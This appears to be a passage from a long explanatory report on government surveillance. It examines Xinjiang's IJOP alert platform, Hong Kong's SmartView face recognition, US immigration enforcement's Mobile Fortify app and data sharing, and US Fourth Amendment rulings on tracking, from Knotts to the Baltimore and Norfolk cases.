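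In Xinjiang, a gap in the record of someone's movements can itself set off an alert, whereas in Norfolk, Virginia, the judge ruled for the city partly because the plate readers left long gaps. If the platform loses track of a phone, an identity card or a vehicle, it sends an officer to find out why. For a vehicle, the alert gives the last recorded location, and the officer picks an explanation from a menu, such as that the car is being repaired or has left Xinjiang. Some people in Ürümqi switched to older phones to avoid the constant searches, but the app also lists giving up a smartphone as suspicious.

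Suspicion also spreads through families. The app tells officers to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number, have moved or have stayed abroad too long. A simple calculation shows how quickly such rules multiply. If 1% of people break a rule and each person has ten relatives, the chance of having at least one relative who broke it is

1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

or almost one in ten. The real figure would be lower if the people who break the rule tend to belong to the same families, but the rule would still flag far more relatives than rule-breakers.

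### A driver who does not own the car

In July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang began reading number plates at the entrance and requiring drivers to swipe their identity cards before buying fuel. The authorities could then tell who was driving a car as well as who owned it.

Suppose a woman fills up her brother's van. The plate is registered to him, but the card identifies her. The platform detects the mismatch and alerts an officer, with a record of when and how often the van has been refuelled. The officer must find out why she was driving and choose a reason: she borrowed the van, bought it, rented it, hired it or had some other reason. The officer then decides whether the matter looks suspicious and needs further investigation.

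A separate alert covers second-hand vehicles and vehicles owned by people on a watchlist. The app then tells officers to search the vehicle, check phones for suspicious software and record who else is travelling in it.

The mismatch rule is clearly meant to catch would-be attackers driving cars registered to somebody else, but people often borrow cars. If 100,000 cars buy fuel in a week and someone other than the owner is driving one in ten of them, the rule produces 10,000 alerts. Even if ten of those drivers were planning a crime, 99.9% of the alerts would concern people who were not planning one.

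The false suspicion in this example comes from treating an ordinary event as a sign of danger. The plate reading, the card and the register are all correct, so better cameras would not prevent it. In the Detroit case, by contrast, the software had matched the wrong man.

### From an alert to a camp

The clearest figures on what happened to flagged people come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), one of the China Cables, secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the cables followed the official templates exactly. According to the bulletin, the platform sent local officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" from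 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" referred to the camps. Officials reported difficulties with people who had moved away, phones registered under other names, and dead people whose identity documents somebody was still using. They also found students and public officials "difficult to handle".

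These figures cover one week, and multiplying them by 52 would not give a reliable annual total. The bulletin cites an instruction of 19 June to push more names to the prefectures, so the week may have been unusually busy. Some of the local figures also do not add up to the totals.

Another leaked file, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, includes officials' reasons for detaining them. Human Rights Watch (2020) examined the file and believes all the detainees are Uyghurs. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers on the list also appeared on a Chinese court's public blacklist, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for court verdicts matching 20 people whose crimes the list named found none, though the public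 database is far from complete.

The list recorded that one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, had "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. It gave the length of the calls in seconds. Researchers rang the number, and the detained woman's sister answered. The sister later heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

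Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for just over 200 of the more than 2,000 detentions, or about 10%. They did not accuse any of these people of committing or supporting violence. Roughly 40 had allegedly downloaded or shared extremist material, and most of the others were related to somebody who had.

The bulletin shows how often alerts led to detention but not what triggered them. The Aksu list gives the reasons that the bulletin lacks, but it omits everyone officials flagged and let go.

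People who had avoided or left the camps could still have their movements restricted. At a checkpoint, the platform can prompt officers to collect information from a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day.

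Officials also used the platform's data to vet people applying for police jobs or poverty relief. In one county, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

### How much of the flagging was automatic

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating when a vehicle's driver is not its owner. Mulvenon described it to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. The evidence favours Human Rights Watch's description for the app's alerts, but nobody has published the central system's code. Under the bulletin, officials must choose a punishment according to a person's tags and their "harmful weights", which suggests some kind of score. The bulletin does not include the weights or identify who set them.

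Officials still had to check each person. By the bulletin's figures, they sent about three-quarters of the people flagged in Hotan prefecture to camps but less than a third of those flagged in Kezhou. The people flagged may have differed, but local decisions probably affected the rates too. Those decisions offered little protection. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that quotas had led officers to detain drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, then call them extremists.

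Later, according to the same official, officers with too many alerts began clearing people with little scrutiny. If the platform had lost track of a farmer, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and record his "yes". This is one anonymous account, but it fits the bulletin's complaints about officials' poor handling of the checks. Automation left officers to check the alerts in person, and their shortcuts could send someone to a camp or spare them.

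An investigation could also start with a weak clue and end with a new record about an innocent person. The Intercept describes an order from the platform to investigate a WeChat group of more than 200 people after someone in it offered free travel. Ürümqi police picked up one man, who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but they confiscated his phone, arranged regular visits to his household and entered him in the system. The real reason seems to have been his eldest sister's religious activity five months earlier.

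### The government's justification

The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism, and that trainees kept their personal freedom. According to the embassy, Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 but none in the three years after the government took action.

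Riots in Ürümqi killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. But an end to attacks would be weak evidence that the platform identified dangerous people, because detaining so many people might prevent some attacks even if officials had chosen them at random. The claim that trainees are free is even harder to accept, because the leaked camp manual requires double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year.

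Most of the evidence about the platform is old. ICIJ reports that the Xinjiang Police Files, a later leak containing thousands of photographs and internal police documents, date mostly from 2017 and 2018. No public document seems to show how the platform works in 2026, how long it keeps records or whether it is still used to send people to camps. In 2019 residents had no formal way to see or correct their own records.

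### "One person, one file"

Police elsewhere in China were building similar systems before the leaks. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes "Police Cloud" systems for tracking activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC had also built an IJOP system for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. It is unclear how officials use that system.

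A newer type of software, known as "one person, one file", is meant to recognise the same person in different records and put everything about them in one file. Older systems left people to organise the data they collected. A Reuters review of more than 50 public documents, published in The Japan Times (2022), found that dozens of Chinese bodies had bought the newer software in four years. One document specified that it should work with partly covered faces and low-resolution pictures, and become more accurate as it gathered more data.

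The police could then look up a person's file instead of searching cameras one at a time. But a wrong match can merge two people's movements, as in cross-camera matching, and each new picture added to the file may seem to confirm the mistake. The documents show what buyers wanted or sellers promised, and contain no independent measure of how often such errors happen.

Besides the police, the buyers included Party bodies, which opened ten of the tenders, and some schools, which wanted to watch for unfamiliar faces outside their gates (Euronews, 2022). According to Silicon UK's *AI-Powered Surveillance Systems 'Spreading In China'*, nine tenders required software that would detect whether a passer-by was Uyghur and connect to police warning systems. Such software would single out people for their apparent ethnicity without first identifying them.

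An investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that American technology had laid the foundation for China's surveillance systems. Sales slowed from 2019, after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang, but by then Chinese companies could build on the technology or replace it. Twenty former American officials and security experts objected in July 2025 to sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because they expected Chinese military and intelligence services to get the chips. Nvidia replied that it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China.

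### Face recognition on Hong Kong's cameras

On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong, a Chinese city with its own police force and privacy law, switched on face recognition in SmartView, the public camera network it began in 2024. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) reports that the city has installed more than 5,000 cameras, and The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) gives a target of 60,000 by 2028. Police also plan to use the software to monitor crowds and read number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

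Hong Kong's stated rules are much narrower than Xinjiang's. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) reports that an inspector must approve each search and that police may keep the data for up to 180 days. Zhao's *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026) reports that the police told the state-run Global Times that officers would review whatever the system flagged and use other methods before acting on it. The police expect the system to help find missing people, including lost children.

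Under these rules a search begins with an officer's request, whereas in Xinjiang the platform can trigger an investigation without one. But the inspector belongs to the same force as the requesting officer, and no judge is involved. The purposes also include protecting national security, which could cover far more than catching thieves. The 180-day limit is half as long as British police keep plate reads, but more than eight times Norfolk's 21 days. That is long enough for police to look back at who attended a protest.

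Sing Tao Daily (星島日報, 2026) reports that the city's police commissioner, Chow Yat-ming, said SmartView had already helped to solve more than 1,000 cases. He spoke three days before face recognition started, so the figure is evidence for the cameras but not for the new software. He was confident police could deal with disguises and declined to disclose technical details. Without knowing the error rate or match threshold, residents cannot tell how often the system will pick out the wrong person.

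Police also want to connect cameras in shopping malls, and may connect the first by the end of the year. A mall that installed cameras to deter shoplifters would then supply pictures of all its customers to a police search system. Police say this complies with the city's privacy law. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026) found no public response from the privacy commissioner by 8 November, eight days before the software went live.

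## Face scans and joined records in US immigration enforcement

US immigration officers can run a face search in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and no published rule requires them to ask anyone first, whereas in Hong Kong an inspector must approve each search. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has had the app since 20 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the AI systems the department uses. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, runs the matching software, which comes from the Japanese company NEC.

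Much of what outsiders know about the app comes from a Privacy Threshold Analysis, an internal form DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a fuller privacy review. Reporters obtained the completed form under freedom of information law for 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

### From a phone camera to a federal record

Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes how ICE officers use the app to identify people. An officer photographs a face, and the app sends the picture to CBP, which searches for a match using its Traveler Verification Service. If there is none, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and software compares the prints with the Department of Homeland Security's main biometric database. A match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, immigration file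 number, family relationships, possible citizenship and whether they may have overstayed a visa. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites reports that a "Super Query" can then find linked addresses, phone numbers, vehicles and firearms.

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) explains that CBP built the service to create a biometric record of who enters and leaves the country, as Congress had ordered. At an airport gate, the software can compare a traveller with photographs of the people booked on that flight. Citizens could decline, and CBP deleted the pictures of those who agreed once it had confirmed their identity.

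An officer in the street has no passenger list to narrow a face search. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports the size of the government collections behind the app. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, says they include pictures from passports, visa applications, airport cameras and fast-track schemes such as Global Entry. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 300 passengers would produce 0.0003 false matches on average, while a search of 1.2 billion images would produce 1,200. The app may not search every image each time, and DHS has told reporters that the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold, but DHS has not published the threshold or the error rate.

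Nobody may refuse a scan. CBP stores every photograph, and the location where it was taken, for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen or the search finds no match. The photographs go into its Automated Targeting System, which it developed to screen travellers and cargo. CBP could later use better software to run a new search on the photograph of someone it failed to identify in 2025.

A failed search is weak evidence of immigration status, because the galleries hold photos of travellers, visa and passport applicants, and people the department has already dealt with. Someone born in Ohio who has never had a passport may well be missing, and so may someone who crossed the border unseen.

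### How far officers can trust a match

ICE has called the results of its facial recognition app a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman detained in a raid. Officers scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

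According to WIRED's February 2026 account of the testimony, the woman was handcuffed and looking down, so the officer moved her to get a picture. He called the first result "a maybe". Officers called out the name it gave to see whether she would react, and when she did not, they tried again. The officer testified that the app did not show how confident the software was in a match, so he had to compare the faces by eye. By contrast, the Michigan analyst who picked out Robert Williams worked at a desk and had a ranked list.

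Even a correct face match cannot prove somebody's status, because the linked record may still list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. EPIC says officers can apparently rely on a match even when there is evidence against it, whereas CBP checks identity documents when a match at the border is in doubt.

EPIC describes a case in which ICE decided that a US citizen could be deported based on "biometric confirmation of his identity". The news report it cites appeared in April 2025, a month before ICE began using Mobile Fortify, so the case is not evidence about the app's accuracy. It does show that officials trusted biometric records too much.

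EPIC also warns that face recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour, and that ICE mainly scans people of colour. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) raises the same concern about a large operation in Minnesota. The British tests of NEC's software are somewhat reassuring about bias at one threshold, but they used far smaller galleries. Nobody outside DHS knows whether the app has a comparable setting.

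In January 2026, eight months after Mobile Fortify launched, DHS listed the app's testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in progress". The White House budget office had told agencies to put such safeguards in place for high-impact AI by 3 April or stop using it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS filled in most of the gaps in its AI inventory in July, three months late. No test results for Mobile Fortify seem to be public.

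### Scans of citizens and observers

Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, or about 420 times a day, according to *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint filed jointly by the State of Illinois and the city of Chicago. The figure is for uses, not people, and no later total seems to be public.

The complaint describes two officers stopping Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen, as he walked home from a Chicago gym without identification. They handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face and then accepted that he was a citizen. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on footage of Border Patrol officers stopping two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One boy said he was 16 and a citizen, and an officer asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

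Bloomberg found that officers have also used the app on people who watch or protest against them. In a sworn statement, Nicole Cleland, a volunteer observer in Minnesota, said that in January 2026 an officer addressed her by name and told her that he had face recognition. Three days later she learned that the government had revoked her Global Entry membership. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that the scan was the reason, and the officer could also have got her name from her number plate.

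That month in Maine, an officer told a woman filming him that she was going into "a nice little database" of domestic terrorists. DHS denies having such a database. A class action there, described in Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*, accuses officers of using phones to scan observers' faces and number plates. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that Maine court records show how ICE's data on the subject of a case can reach CBP's screening. An ordinary case record might therefore be enough for an observer to face consequences at an airport, even if they are not on a list of terrorists.

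In November 2025 CBP released a face recognition app for local police who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. The app displays an instruction either to contact ICE about the person or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a plan that could extend face scanning to more than a thousand agencies.

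DHS also wants a single search covering the faces, fingerprints and irises held by all its agencies. WIRED noted that this might mean converting old records or rebuilding them with a new algorithm.

### Files and maps of likely addresses

ICE uses face scans to look up a person's records, and it also uses analysis platforms to find people by searching records. Palantir, an American data company, has supplied ICE's case management software for years, and in April 2025 ICE gave it $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. Kimery reports that Palantir's system is expanding its case management, biometrics and analytics in a "lakehouse", a single store for both raw files and organised tables.

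In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide and an officer's testimony. ELITE puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. Its sources include the federal health department, immigration applications and a commercial database. An officer can draw a shape on the map to list the people inside it.

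If the scores are accurate, one in five addresses rated at 80% will be wrong, and officers who go there will meet whoever lives there now. The map can also lead officers to scan people who are not on it, because they choose neighbourhoods with many pins and then question and scan people they meet there. Illinois says that nearly half of the arrests in the first two weeks of the Chicago operation were "collateral", meaning that officers had been looking for someone else.

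The table shows why agencies first collected some of these records and how the government justifies their new use.

| Records | Original purpose | Basis claimed for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Border, visa and passport photographs | Checking travellers and issuing documents | Immigration statutes and existing privacy notices |
| Driving licence records | Licensing drivers | Federal law letting states share them with government agencies |
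| Addresses from tax returns | Collecting tax | An exception to tax secrecy for criminal investigations |
| Medicaid enrolment records | Paying for health care | A 1952 law on records of foreigners' identity and location |
| Phone locations and data broker files | Advertising, marketing and credit | Purchase on the open market |

ICE's legal claim to tax records is weaker than its claim to the other records it uses. In 2025 it asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. The exception to taxpayer confidentiality covers criminal investigations, but most deportation cases are civil, and the requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's address itself. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the IRS had broken the law and blocked further sharing under that policy.

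The government had more success in court with its claim to Medicaid records. The 1952 law tells federal agencies to give immigration authorities information about the identity and location of foreigners. In December 2025 another judge relied on it to let ICE use addresses and other basic details from the states that had sued, but not medical records or information about citizens and permanent residents. The ruling may be a sound reading of a broad statute, but it means that a family's application for health cover can lead officers to their home, and some families will probably stop applying.

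States control their driving licence records, but they share them through a network called Nlets that federal agencies can query. A 2022 study from Georgetown University estimated that ICE could find the licence records of three in four American adults. The Automated Targeting System, which stores street scans, can also get data from Nlets and commercial data companies.

### Data the government buys

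ICE buys face searches from Clearview. Federal agencies have had access to Flock's license plate reads and have bought phone location data that apps collect for advertisers. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*, describes an inspector general's finding that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service violated their own privacy policies when they bought and used such location data. DHS is still interested in this data, according to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*.

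The data identifies a phone by an advertising number instead of a name, but the ACLU points out that the phone's movements are enough to identify its owner. DHS's privacy officer asked CBP to explain how its analysts linked advertising numbers to people.

*DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Cushing, 2026) relays a report that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and send tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Drivers stopped this way may never learn that a payment was the reason.

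### The department's case

DHS says the app speeds up identification for officers in the field, who often have little information and must otherwise search several separate systems. That is surely true, and the speed can help the person they have stopped. The government's audit office found that ICE arrested 674 possible US citizens and deported 70 between late 2014 and early 2020, before the app existed. A quick and accurate check could have spared some of them. Such a check seems to have ended Gutierrez's detention, though officers had already handcuffed him.

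The department has not published how many people officers released because of a scan or how many they held because of a wrong one. It would need to publish both figures to show that the app reduces mistaken detentions overall. An easier check may also lead officers to stop more people. If scanning cut the share of stops that ended in a wrongful detention from 2% to 1%, but officers made 3,000 stops instead of 1,000, the number of people wrongly detained would rise from 20 to 30. Officers in Illinois were under pressure to do more. The state says that in January 2025 immigration officials set each field office a target of 75 arrests a day.

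DHS also says it already has the legal authority, citing immigration laws that let it enforce the rules and verify identity. Illinois replies that Congress authorised biometric collection only in particular places and cases, such as from visa applicants, at entry and exit, and once deportation proceedings have begun. The department treats a face scan as a faster way of asking for identification. That comparison is harder to defend for the 15 years of storage, because an officer who glances at a driving licence does not keep a copy.

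DHS used to have stricter rules. A 2023 directive barred officers from relying on face recognition alone for any enforcement action and let citizens opt out of uses outside law enforcement. Illinois says the department rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, the same month DHS completed the form approving the app.

### The Privacy Act and computer matching

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal law on how agencies handle personal records. It covers any "system of records", a collection that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing each system, and it needs a person's written consent to disclose their record unless an exception applies.

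The exceptions give agencies wide latitude to join databases. An agency can share a record with its own staff who need it for their work, and DHS treats itself as one agency, so CBP can pass a border photograph to ICE under this exception. An agency can also disclose records for a "routine use", which it defines itself in its notice, provided that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Another exception lets an agency disclose specified records when the head of a law enforcement agency requests them in writing.

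In 1988, Congress added rules on computer matching that require a written agreement between the agencies and approval by an internal board. Before anyone loses a benefit because two databases matched, officials must usually verify the result independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it.

But these rules apply only to matches about federal benefits, debts arising from them, or government staff and payroll. They do not cover comparing a face or an address with immigration files to find people to deport. Someone who might lose food aid over a wrong match therefore has more legal protection than someone who might be detained over one.

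The act has other gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is looking for have no rights under it. It also lets law enforcement agencies exempt many of their systems from a person's right to see and correct records, and CBP has done this for parts of the Automated Targeting System. One provision may help observers by forbidding agencies to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within authorised law enforcement activity. The government will presumably rely on that last exception.

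The form for Mobile Fortify stated that the app needed both a Privacy Act notice and a privacy impact assessment, which a 2002 law requires. Privacy officers then decided existing documents were enough. One was a 2019 assessment of an ICE database. EPIC objects that this assessment covers people already under investigation or facing deportation, not anyone an officer happens to meet. ICE's privacy office took a similar approach to the app for local police, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

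The public may not see the next such form. DHS has told staff to label these forms as drafts exempt from disclosure and has reportedly removed CBP officials who questioned whether that was legal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*.

### Lawsuits, bills and state laws

Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 over the scans and other tactics, and Minnesota officials filed a separate case over the operation there. DHS called both lawsuits "baseless", Smart Cities Dive reports. Judge Sara Ellis heard argument on 2 September on the government's request to dismiss the Illinois case, and set 17 November for a ruling. The court had granted no relief by the start of November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. The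 Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is suing for records about the app.

Democrats in Congress introduced a bill in January 2026 to confine the apps to ports of entry. In February they introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition and make them delete the data they had collected. Neither bill seems to have become law.

States have little power over what federal officers do with a phone. Illinois's biometric privacy act, which was used against Clearview, applies only to private companies, so Illinois has to rely on its constitution and on the limits of federal law. States can do more about the records they hold. A 2019 New York law bars the state's licensing department from giving drivers' records to immigration agencies without a court order, and in December 2025 a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's challenge to it.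 The law does not cover New Yorkers' passport photographs, which are federal records.

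## When tracking in public becomes a search: US courts from Baltimore to Chatrie

State laws can do little about a federal officer with a phone, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution binds every police force in the country. It forbids unreasonable searches, though "search" has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Police search someone if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, or if they trespass on the person's property to get information. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If what police do is not a search, the amendment does not limit how often they do it or to how many people.

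### One car on a public road

The older rule on public movements comes from *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers in Minnesota hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help follow a car to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who looks and so has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another".

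Knotts had warned that such a rule would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The justices answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ever ran that kind of dragnet. In 1984 they added that using a beeper to learn what is inside a home is a search. Justice Elena Kagan retold much of this history in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's latest ruling on tracking.

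### Jones and Carpenter

In 2005 police in Washington attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its position for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in 2012 that this was a search. Five of them reasoned that officers had trespassed by attaching the device to the car. That reasoning does not help a driver photographed by a camera on a pole, because the camera never touches the car.

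Five justices also thought the tracking had invaded Jones's privacy (Sonia Sotomayor took both views). Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that police hardly ever did it, so people reasonably expected that nobody was recording their every trip. Alito thought brief tracking was acceptable and four weeks was too long, but he did not say at what point tracking became too long. Sotomayor worried about brief tracking too, because one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a mosque can reveal something private.

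The Court applied these ideas to phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day, mostly from a 127-day period. The majority held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that police invade it by obtaining seven days of such records. It did not rule on shorter periods, called its decision narrow, and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

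The majority gave several reasons for treating phone records differently from Knotts's beeper. The records cover everybody, including people nobody suspects, and they let police trace past movements at almost no cost. A plate-reader archive does the same. But people also carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, where roadside cameras cannot record them.

### Mosaic theory and its critics

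Lawyers call the reasoning behind these opinions mosaic theory, a name from national security cases in which government lawyers argued for keeping harmless-looking documents secret because an enemy could piece them together. In 2010 the appeals court in Jones's case used that argument against the government, writing that someone who knows all of a man's travels can tell whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is having medical treatment, "and not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts".

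The best argument for the theory is that repeated sightings can support an inference that a single sighting can't. Suppose a plate reader stands beside a dialysis clinic that patients attend three mornings a week, and 1% of local drivers are patients. The camera records a patient's car on 90% of clinic mornings and any other driver's car on 30%. A single read triples the odds that the driver is a patient, which raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. Reads on nine clinic mornings in a row multiply the odds by 3^9, or 19,683, which raises the probability to 99.5%.

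Each of those nine reads reveals almost nothing by itself. If a court asks about each one separately whether it invaded the driver's privacy, the answer will be no nine times, although police can now be nearly sure of a medical fact. (The calculation assumes that other drivers pass the clinic at random. Someone who works next door would produce the same nine reads.)

Orin Kerr, now a law professor at Stanford, published the best-known objection to mosaic theory in 2012. Courts had always examined police conduct one step at a time and asked whether each step was a search. Under mosaic theory, the fortieth observation can turn the previous 39 into a search, yet an officer has to know beforehand whether to get a warrant. Kerr asked how long tracking must last, which tools count, whether a week of camera footage and a week of phone records should be counted together, and what happens to the evidence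 police gathered before the tracking became a search. He expected judges to give inconsistent answers for years and thought legislatures could set clearer limits.

Kerr was largely right about the inconsistency. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston split three to three on whether police had carried out a search by aiming a pole camera at a house for eight months. Two years earlier, the highest court in Massachusetts had accepted mosaic theory for plate readers, saying that enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search. It held that four cameras on two bridges were too few, but didn't say how many would be enough. Noffsinger argues in *The New McCarthyism* that the court misunderstood both plate readers and the theory.

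Supporters reply that judges do pick numbers when they have to. In 1991, the Supreme Court gave police 48 hours to have a judge review an arrest made without a warrant. In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani proposed that using a new tool should count as a search if it makes tracking at least ten times cheaper. Using almost any plate-reader network would be a search under that test, which may be too strict, since much ordinary police equipment saves that much labour. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, studied hundreds of rulings that followed Carpenter and found that judges mostly looked at how revealing the data was, how much of it there was and whether people had any choice about producing it. Those factors are vague, but police and judges already apply a similarly vague standard, "probable cause", every day.

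The most practical reply is to draw the line by type of technology instead of by number of observations, so that an officer needs a warrant for even one minute of certain kinds of records. The Supreme Court took this approach to phone location data in 2026. Courts no longer have to decide how many observations of a phone's location amount to a search, but they still have to decide which other technologies require the same treatment.

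### Dots over Baltimore

The ruling on surveillance most like a city camera network came from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph the city from planes. The planes covered around 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, which had to apply the ruling in the Norfolk case. The company kept the images for 45 days, or indefinitely if legal proceedings required it.

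The images were deliberately coarse, so each person appeared as a blurred dot. An analyst could start at the place and time of a shooting and follow a dot backwards and forwards in time. The dot alone didn't identify anyone, but the person might pass a street camera that showed their face, get into a car that a plate reader recorded a minute later, or spend the evening at a house whose owner police could look up.

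Local activists sued. The programme ended after what the court called "mixed results", but police still held some of the images, so the case continued. In 2021 the full Fourth Circuit ruled for the activists by eight votes to seven, holding that police would probably violate the Fourth Amendment if they looked at the stored images without a warrant.

The city's main defence was that the planes identified nobody, and that police got names only from other tools, which they could lawfully use. The majority answered that the police in Carpenter had also needed other information, because phone mast records placed Carpenter only somewhere within an area of up to four square miles and investigators had to work out the rest. The majority denied that it was adding several lawful tools together to make one unlawful search. In its view, the search happened when police opened the aerial record, because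 that record contained the movements. Police used the street cameras and plate readers only to identify the people being tracked.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson argued in the main dissent that the planes alone could not track a person from one day to the next. They did not fly at night, so an analyst lost every dot at dusk and could not tell which dot was the same person the next morning. Police needed street cameras or plate readers to make that link, and courts have long allowed both. Wilkinson did not see how combining lawful tools could be unlawful. He also wanted judges to leave a city with more than 300 murders a year some room to experiment.

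The majority has the better argument about names. Most people start and end the day at home, so a full record of someone's movements nearly identifies them even without a name, as the phone studies described earlier found. Wilkinson's point about gaps is harder to answer. The majority replied that weeks of daytime tracks reveal a person's habits even with the nights missing. That is convincing for 12 hours of continuous coverage, but much less so for cameras that record a car for a moment every few miles.

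### Whether Norfolk's drivers could sue

The Baltimore ruling binds federal trial judges in Virginia, so the two drivers who sued Norfolk relied on it heavily. Judge Mark Davis let their case go ahead in February 2025 because their complaint plausibly described a dragnet. After seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city on 27 January 2026.

Davis distinguished between collecting data and querying it. Norfolk's system collects data when it photographs a car and stores the picture, and an officer queries the data by looking up a plate. The distinction determined what the drivers could sue over, because federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered an injury or are about to suffer one. The city argued that Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington had not been injured, since no officer had ever looked them up.

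Davis held that the plaintiffs could challenge the collection of data, because the cameras photograph their cars every time they pass, and appeals courts have let people sue over the government's copying of their messages without having to prove that anybody read them. But he held that they could not challenge the querying of that data, because it had not happened to them and they did not expect it to.

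Most rulings on police tracking come from cases in which criminal defendants try to keep evidence out of court. People recorded incidentally rarely get a hearing, so the finding on collection may help them even though these two drivers lost. But in both Carpenter and the Baltimore case, the search took place when police looked at the records, a step the drivers had no standing to challenge. People can challenge a query only if police looked them up, and they may never find out about it unless prosecutors charge them.

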